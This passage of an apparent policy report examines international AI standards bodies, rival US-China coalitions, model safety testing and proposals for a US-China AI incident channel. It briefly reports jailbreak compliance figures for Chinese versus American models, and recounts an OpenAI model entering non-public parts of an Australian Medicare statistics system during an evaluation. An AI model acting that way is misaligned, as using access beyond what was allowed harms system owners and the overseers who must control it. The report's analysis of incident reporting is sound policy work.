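The most important technical forum is SC 42, the AI committee that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and it first met in Beijing in 2018. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI risks. The committee has made more progress on terms and procedures than on dangerous abilities. For example, a company can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without proving that its model refuses to help with weapons.

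In December 2025 ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, promised to pay more attention to the social effects of AI and to human rights in their standards, according to the ITU. This broader scope may make agreement harder, because the US and China disagree more about human rights than about how to score an AI test.

The UN's scientific panel supplies evidence, but its co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they feared this would politicise the panel. The Global Dialogue includes every UN member, but its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. In consultations before the first session, governments ranked building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Standards for testing the most advanced models are of little use to governments that can barely run a model.

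The International AI Safety Report, which summarises research for governments, has advisers from both coalitions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists nominees from China and three other WAICO signatories (Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya), as well as from Pax Silica members such as India, Israel and Japan. The United States backed the first report in 2025 but not the second.

This report may have had more practical influence than its modest role suggests. Tanner and colleagues write that participants at a July 2026 meeting said the report's three risk categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law and guide how China tracks these risks. This evidence is secondhand, and the speakers were anonymous. If the speakers are right, China has already adopted shared definitions without an agreement with Washington.

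The network of AI institutes is the only forum on the list that does not include China. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

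*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the network's first full guidance document, a practical guide for testers that members completed in July. The guidance explains how to choose benchmarks, bring out a model's full abilities, keep logs and make results comparable. The members plan to work on AI agents next.

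China is unlikely to join the network while Washington describes it as it does now. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, lists countering "authoritarian influence" as one aim of US participation. But the guidance is public, so a Chinese laboratory can follow it anyway. Kenya belongs to the network and has also signed the WAICO agreement, and there appears to be no report of an American objection.

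Washington will also sign general statements on AI with Beijing. On 23 July 2026, a week after the WAICO ceremony, both joined the other members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies, in backing open-source models with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). Such wording is easy to sign because members don't have to agree on how to measure it. In November, Stan's *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says* (2026) reported that the Chinese official chairing APEC's senior meetings had announced a consensus on safe use.

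### How bloc pressure could divide the tests

Bloc pressure could make votes on technical standards political. ISO approves a draft international standard only if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against. If 40 national standards institutes voted, 11 could stop a standard. The institutes now vote mostly on technical and commercial grounds, but governments that demand loyalty elsewhere might start to demand it in these votes. Michael Caster of the human-rights group ARTICLE 19, writing for CEIAS, expects WAICO members to promote Chinese approaches in other, more influential forums. US partners could promote American approaches in the same way.

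If the committee stalled, each bloc might write its own tests. Suppose both bar any model that gets more than half of their secret biology questions right, and a new model scores 45% on the American set and 60% on the Chinese one. The model may be dangerous, or the Chinese questions may be easier. Regulators would have to compare the two sets to find out, but they couldn't because each bloc keeps its questions secret.

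Two sets of tests would also encourage forum shopping, in which a developer or government picks the more lenient authority. A developer that failed one bloc's test could launch in the other, and a country seeking investment could accept the easier certificate. This has not happened yet, since neither coalition issues certificates.

Fear of being seen to cooperate could do harm much sooner. In August, Senator Rick Scott's office (2026) published a letter asking the Justice Department to investigate agreements between California, including its public university system, and Chinese bodies. A researcher at Berkeley, a centre of AI safety work, might reasonably avoid a joint testing project with Chinese researchers even if it was legal.

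Rival blocs could disrupt a good deal of existing cooperation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* reports that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for Americans. But most American papers on AI safety have no foreign author, so shared standards depend on a fairly small group of people.

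### Faster work in smaller groups

Blocs could also help, because like-minded governments agree more quickly. The network of institutes met in San Diego in December 2025, published a list of agreed practices in February and finished its first guidance document in July. An ISO standard usually takes about three years, and AI models change a lot in that time. The comparison is uneven, because the network's guidance does not need a formal vote by dozens of countries. But a tested draft from ten institutes would give the larger ISO committee a useful start.

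Some middle powers are already trying to develop standards that both blocs could share. Jhoo (2026), in *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules*, reports that the standards bodies of South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada agreed in June 2026 to develop definitions and test methods together. They plan to try these in factories and health care, then submit joint drafts to SC 42, where American and Chinese engineers can both revise them. The head of the Korean agency said the pact would "amplify a broader range of voices in AI standardization". The five countries left the United States out of the project, although four of them helped found Pax Silica.

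BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes similar hopes among policy experts in Ottawa, some of whom doubted that the United States was a "good-faith actor" on AI safety. The *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, proposes starting with particular fields, such as health care and cybersecurity, rather than waiting for agreement on broad principles. That seems sensible for standards, since two governments can agree on how to test a program that reads X-rays without first resolving their political differences.

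Small groups do not need exclusive membership to work quickly. Kenya's signature in Shanghai did not stop the network from finishing its guidance within about two weeks of the signing. Reconciling the blocs' standards gets harder with time, because companies that have paid to meet one set of tests will resist paying to meet another. If governments want a bloc's early work to become a common standard, they should probably share drafts outside the bloc before making them compulsory.

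### Whether standards travel with the technology

Some people in both camps expect standards to spread more through products than through committees. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* predicts that American standards for using and developing AI will spread abroad as American technology does. Blablová thinks Chinese norms may likewise spread with Chinese infrastructure and models.

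A ministry that builds a service on Alibaba's Qwen starts with Qwen's default behaviour, including which requests it refuses, and the ministry's programmers learn the tools that work with Qwen. If thousands of organisations do this, a developer's choices can become a standard without any government approving them.

Laws spread less easily than technical habits. DoorDash and Airbnb use Chinese models but remain subject to American law, and India's plan to host DeepSeek on Indian servers would keep the data in the country. Buyers can also retrain a model to remove its refusals. There is decent evidence that technology spreads technical habits, but rather weak evidence that it spreads safety rules.

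### Measured differences between Chinese and Western models

If safety practices spread with models, the safety of those models matters. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards. Anthropic cites the starkest figures, a compliance rate of 94% for a DeepSeek model and 8% for American models.

Chance cannot explain a gap as wide as the one between 8% and 94%. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, whose true score on similar questions probably lies between 74% and 89%. With random error of that size, a rival that answers 87 correctly might be no better.

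The comparison also covers only one jailbreaking technique and a 2025 DeepSeek model that newer models have overtaken. The testers worked for the US government, which wants other countries to buy American AI. A Chinese institute could download the same model and repeat the test, and a matching result would persuade a buyer in Jakarta more than another American result would.

Chinese safety work draws on much of the same thinking as Western work. China has its own AI Safety Governance Framework and a draft system of safety standards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites both, along with safety frameworks from Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum. Engineers who read the same documents may develop similar tests even if their governments never negotiate.

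### Moonshot's decision to limit hacking skills

The Chinese company Moonshot is the best recent example of voluntary convergence. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

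Moonshot gave up some performance without any international agreement requiring it to, and it published the size of the loss. But the model still scored far above its predecessor's 33%, so the world got a much more capable hacking tool. If a common standard had set a limit of, say, 50%, this model would have failed it.

Moonshot also chose a different kind of safeguard from its American rivals. Anthropic can filter requests on its own servers, but Moonshot planned to publish its model's weights, and users running their own copies would leave out a filter. Removing the knowledge during training protects every copy, at least until someone retrains one on the missing material. A standard that required server filters would suit American companies but be useless for most Chinese models. A standard that covered both would have to set a limit on what a determined user can get a model to do, and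 let developers choose how to meet it.

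## Can rival blocs report AI incidents to each other?

A model can pass every agreed test and still do damage once people use it. Other governments can limit the damage only if they hear about it in time. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. As of early December there was no public sign that the channel was working, and the agreement covers no other country.

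### Databases, legal duties and warnings

People use "incident reporting" to mean adding cases to a public database, telling a regulator because the law requires it, or warning another government.

Databases of AI incidents help researchers see patterns in them. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which a non-profit group runs. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, has a monitor that finds cases in news reports. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) lists 29 items that a report can contain, including what happened and when, how bad the harm was, who suffered it, which industry was using the system, and details of the system's data, model and task. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it led to harm, such as an injury, a disrupted power supply or a violation of rights. It calls an event a hazard if it could plausibly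 have led to harm. Governments don't have to adopt the framework.

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that sell in Europe, including American and Chinese ones. A company that supplies a high-risk system, such as one that helps run a power grid, must report a serious incident to the regulator in the country where it happened. It normally has 15 days from learning of the incident, but 10 if someone died and two if critical infrastructure suffered serious and irreversible disruption. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying most of the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027, so regulators may not receive many of these reports yet.

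Under a separate duty in force since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets similar deadlines for these reports and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights.

A warning from one government to another needs to arrive much faster than a report covering the OECD's 29 items, and it can leave most of them out. The officials who receive it want to know what is happening and how to stop it.

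| | Public database | EU AI Act | US-China channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone | The company | Either government |
| Who receives the report | The public | A national regulator or the AI Office | The other government |
| Deadline | None | Usually 2 to 15 days | None announced |
| Contents | Harm, system and context | Cause, effects and remedies | None announced |
| Penalty for silence | None | Possible fines | None announced |

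A government cannot pass on a warning it has not received from its own companies. Domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both the United States and China, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The 2026 talks began with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Washington issued no matching statement at first, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists,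 and expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks.

The talks took longer. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) said in July that officials hoped to meet before President Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. The US and China discussed AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

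Xi's visit produced the agreement on incidents. China's official list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House also confirmed the channel, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's list also includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November.

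The two governments use different names for the talks. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's list uses "AI" throughout. The difference is probably harmless, but people sending urgent warnings need to use words the same way, and neither government has published a definition of an incident.

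Few details of the US-China AI dialogue emerged in the autumn. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman said to ask the department responsible, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He said the two countries were still establishing the dialogue (Shi and Liu, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, 2026).

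Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". On AI, China's foreign ministry reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks together and keep the technology under human control, and that Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence. The ministry described no agreed safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out. Trump told the wider summit the same day that he opposed global AI regulation.

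The most specific claim about Shenzhen comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to attack. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. If the understanding holds, it goes further than the 2024 Biden-Xi statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

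The AI talks have moved more slowly than the trade talks. The two countries' new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry announced it within a week (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Neither government appears to have announced a November session of the AI dialogue, a contact office for incidents or a test message. Officials may have done more in private, but publicly they have only agreed to build an incident channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

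### The IAPS proposal

Karson and Koh wrote their recommendations after the May summit, before the two governments had agreed to a channel. The recommendations are the most detailed public suggestion of what the channel could look like.

They would use the channel when an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Examples include criminals stealing a frontier model's weights and spreading them around the world, or a hijacked AI system attacking critical infrastructure in several countries. A gradual decline in a model's performance would not qualify.

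A message would contain technical facts and leave out blame, intelligence and arguments about policy. It might say that a certain agent has been deleting files on one type of server since 4 a.m. that day, and that blocking a list of addresses stops it. Karson and Koh suggest that the two governments base a standard form on existing work such as the OECD's framework.

The proposal would put the State Department in charge on the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. The State Department already runs the American end of a channel for reducing nuclear risks. China's foreign ministry would be its counterpart, supported by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates AI. The proposal uses civilian agencies because governments tend to break off military contacts first when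 relations worsen.

The existing hotlines have a poor record. Calls on the Defense Telephone Link require 48 hours' notice. Chinese officials did not answer calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan in 2001. In 2022 Beijing cancelled several military dialogues over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the defence link went unused.

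As safeguards, Karson and Koh suggest making the channel voluntary and attaching no other commitments, so neither government would give anything up by joining. Officials would exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep it working, and would use other channels for attacks clearly attributable to a state. To stop China demanding concessions in return for taking part, Karson and Koh rely mainly on both governments being worried about the same things. There is some evidence for this, since Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals, and China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

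These features would make the channel easy to agree on but also easy to ignore. Chinese officials could have answered the telephone in 1999 and 2001, but they did not. Routine messages may help a little, because officials are more likely to answer a caller they already know, but officials ordered to stay silent would still not answer.

### What could stop a warning

Warning a rival about an incident can reveal a weakness. If an American AI agent breaks into servers through an unknown flaw, a warning detailed enough to be useful would reveal the flaw to Beijing before most Americans have fixed it. Limiting messages to technical facts does not solve this, because attackers want those facts. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges that leave out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).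 That would be safer, but the other side might need the details in an emergency.

Officials can apply Karson and Koh's exclusion of state attacks only if they know who is responsible, and in the first hours they often won't. If a government quickly told the other side "this is our system and we did not intend it", that would reduce the danger Xiao describes, of a government mistaking a malfunction for an attack. But the other side would have to believe the message, and a real attacker could send the same one.

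False alarms are unavoidable because officials have to choose between speed and certainty. Suppose American agencies see 100 worrying events a year, of which two turn out to be serious. If they report all 100, 98% of the reports will be false alarms, and Chinese officials will soon stop reading them carefully. If they wait until they are sure, the warnings about the two serious events may arrive too late. Labeling each report with the sender's level of confidence would help, but only if both sides did it honestly.

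Even officials who want to send a warning may lack the authority to do so. Asia Society finds that in both countries the agencies that understand frontier models have little power, while those with power cannot test the models themselves. The clearest American example is CAISI, which tests the leading developers' models with their consent but cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency (NSA) has expertise and influence, but an American spy agency would be an awkward contact for Beijing. In China, too, many agencies have an interest in AI, but none is clearly empowered to judge frontier risks.

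In practice Bessent has led the American side, because the dialogue grew out of trade talks he runs. He is close to the president, which matters in an emergency, but the Treasury has few AI staff and no technical laboratory. The State Department and CAISI would be better suited to handling warnings at any hour.

### One faulty update in four countries

Suppose an American company's coding agent is working on an open-source program that compresses files. It submits a change with a hidden error, and the volunteers who maintain the program accept it. Over the next two days, files become unreadable at a German hospital group, a Chinese bank and a Kazakh power company, all of which use the program. The American company checks its logs and finds that its agent wrote the faulty code.

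Nobody is required to report an incident to a public database. A journalist or engineer may eventually submit the case, and anyone in the four countries could then read it. But if the company stays quiet, the entry may never mention AI.

European law would require more. A general coding tool probably does not count as a high-risk system, but if the agent runs on one of the most powerful general-purpose models, the model's developer has to report a serious incident to the AI Office. Under the code of practice, the developer would have two days if the error seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and up to 15 days if it seriously harmed patients' health. The hospital group would probably also have to warn German authorities within 24 hours under EU cybersecurity law. German authorities would therefore learn about the broken files before the AI Office learned that an AI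 agent had caused the problem.

The company might not have to tell anyone in the United States. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but the law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so unreadable files might not qualify. The Chinese bank would have to report a major failure to its own authorities, within an hour if the bank counts as critical infrastructure. But it could tell them only that a program had damaged its files and, after some investigation, that the bad code came from America.

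A US-China channel could help most here. Chinese officials might reasonably suspect sabotage, and an early American message could explain the error and identify the faulty version. But the company would first have to tell the US government, which would then have to decide that the incident was serious enough to report. A threat to hospital patients would probably meet Karson and Koh's definition, but unreadable bank records might not.

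Kazakhstan belongs to both AI coalitions, but neither appears to have a system for warning members about incidents. The power company would probably learn what to do from the program's maintainers, who would publish a corrected version and a notice for all users. This could easily be faster than diplomacy. But users might not learn from the notice that an AI agent was to blame or whether it had changed other programs. Officials in Brussels and perhaps Beijing would have that information before those in Astana did.

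If the agent ran on a Chinese open-weight model, the incident would be harder to trace. The developer could not see what someone did with a downloaded copy, so the Chinese government might know no more about the cause than the US government.

A milder case has already happened. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is a founding member of Pax Silica, but membership did not entitle it to a warning. A US-China channel would not cover such an incident either, because it involves an American model and an Australian system. EconoTimes does not report when OpenAI told the Australian government.

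### The cryptography findings of December 2026

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, was a much bigger disclosure. The two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected. Both companies plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027.

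The US government told at least one ally about the discovery. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), it briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. On 2 December, three days before the companies' statement, the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards.

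There appears to be no public report that Washington told China, or any other state outside Pax Silica, before the announcement. It is also unclear whether Washington told other members of the coalition in advance. Britain is a founding member, but Washington more likely briefed it because of their long intelligence partnership.

None of the three kinds of reporting system required anyone to tell other governments. The OECD might call the discovery a hazard but not an incident, because it had not caused harm. The EU's serious-incident rules also depend on harm. Karson and Koh's definition does not clearly fit either, because the models had not malfunctioned and nobody had misused them. The companies and the US government therefore chose which governments to tell about a discovery that could affect computers in every country.

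Keeping the details secret made sense because a published method would help criminals and spies read other people's messages before the owners could change their systems. But governments do not need the method to protect themselves. The newer standards are public, so any country can act on the advice to switch to them, which every country has had since 5 December.

Those who heard earlier still had an advantage. Spies can record encrypted messages now and decode them later, so every week of delay leaves more messages at risk. Governments without a briefing also have to work out which systems to replace first. They got one useful clue from the press when Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that a standard widely used in online finance was safe.

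The episode could also make the incident channel harder to build. The NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. Chinese officials now know that the US government may have learned of weaknesses in codes they use. Even if the US government acted only to protect its own networks, Chinese officials have reason to wonder what it will leave out of future warnings.

### Whether the channel can survive bloc pressure

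The events of November suggest that Trump and Xi can keep talking while their governments build rival blocs. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, and the next day Washington restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Asked about the declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" but said the two sides were still in contact about the summit, according to *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026). Trump and Xi met three days later. Bessent said afterwards that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

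Bloc pressure alone therefore probably won't end the channel, even if the August letter goes out. Each side can share a warning without giving up bloc members or chips, and both would lose if they mistook an accident for an attack. The bigger danger is a sudden crisis, such as a confrontation over Taiwan, because Beijing has stopped answering in past crises. A trade dispute could also interrupt the dialogue, which grew out of the trade talks, and the current truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

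Bloc pressure could still make the messages less useful. An American official who is telling Kazakhstan to avoid Chinese AI will find it awkward to describe an American failure to Beijing. Asia Society even names Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, as a possible participant in the dialogue, although it notes he has not focused much on governing frontier models. Separate staff for the coalition and the channel would make frank exchanges a little easier.

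### What middle powers would hear

The planned channel mostly leaves out middle powers. They would benefit if it prevented a war or stopped a runaway system, but they would receive no messages and have no say in what counts as an incident. Karson and Koh propose starting with the United States and China, because those two countries lead in frontier AI, and leaving room for more participants later. China says the UN should play the central role in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), but its agreement with Washington on the channel does not mention the UN.

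The two governments could fix part of this with little effort. For any incident they discuss, they could promise to publish the names of the affected products and the remedy within a few days, leaving out anything an attacker could use. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident already requires governments to tell the countries at risk, and many software companies publish similar notices.

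Until then, a middle power has to rely on public notices, a friendly government or its own laws. The EU is in the best position because foreign developers that sell there have to report incidents to its AI Office, whether or not the US and China share information with each other. The light regulation promoted in the American AI Opportunity statement would weaken that source of information if European governments adopted it. Kazakhstan could copy the EU's rules, but a developer might leave such a small market. Kazakhstan would do better to adopt the rules jointly with its neighbours, or to ask the EU to share some of the reports it receives.
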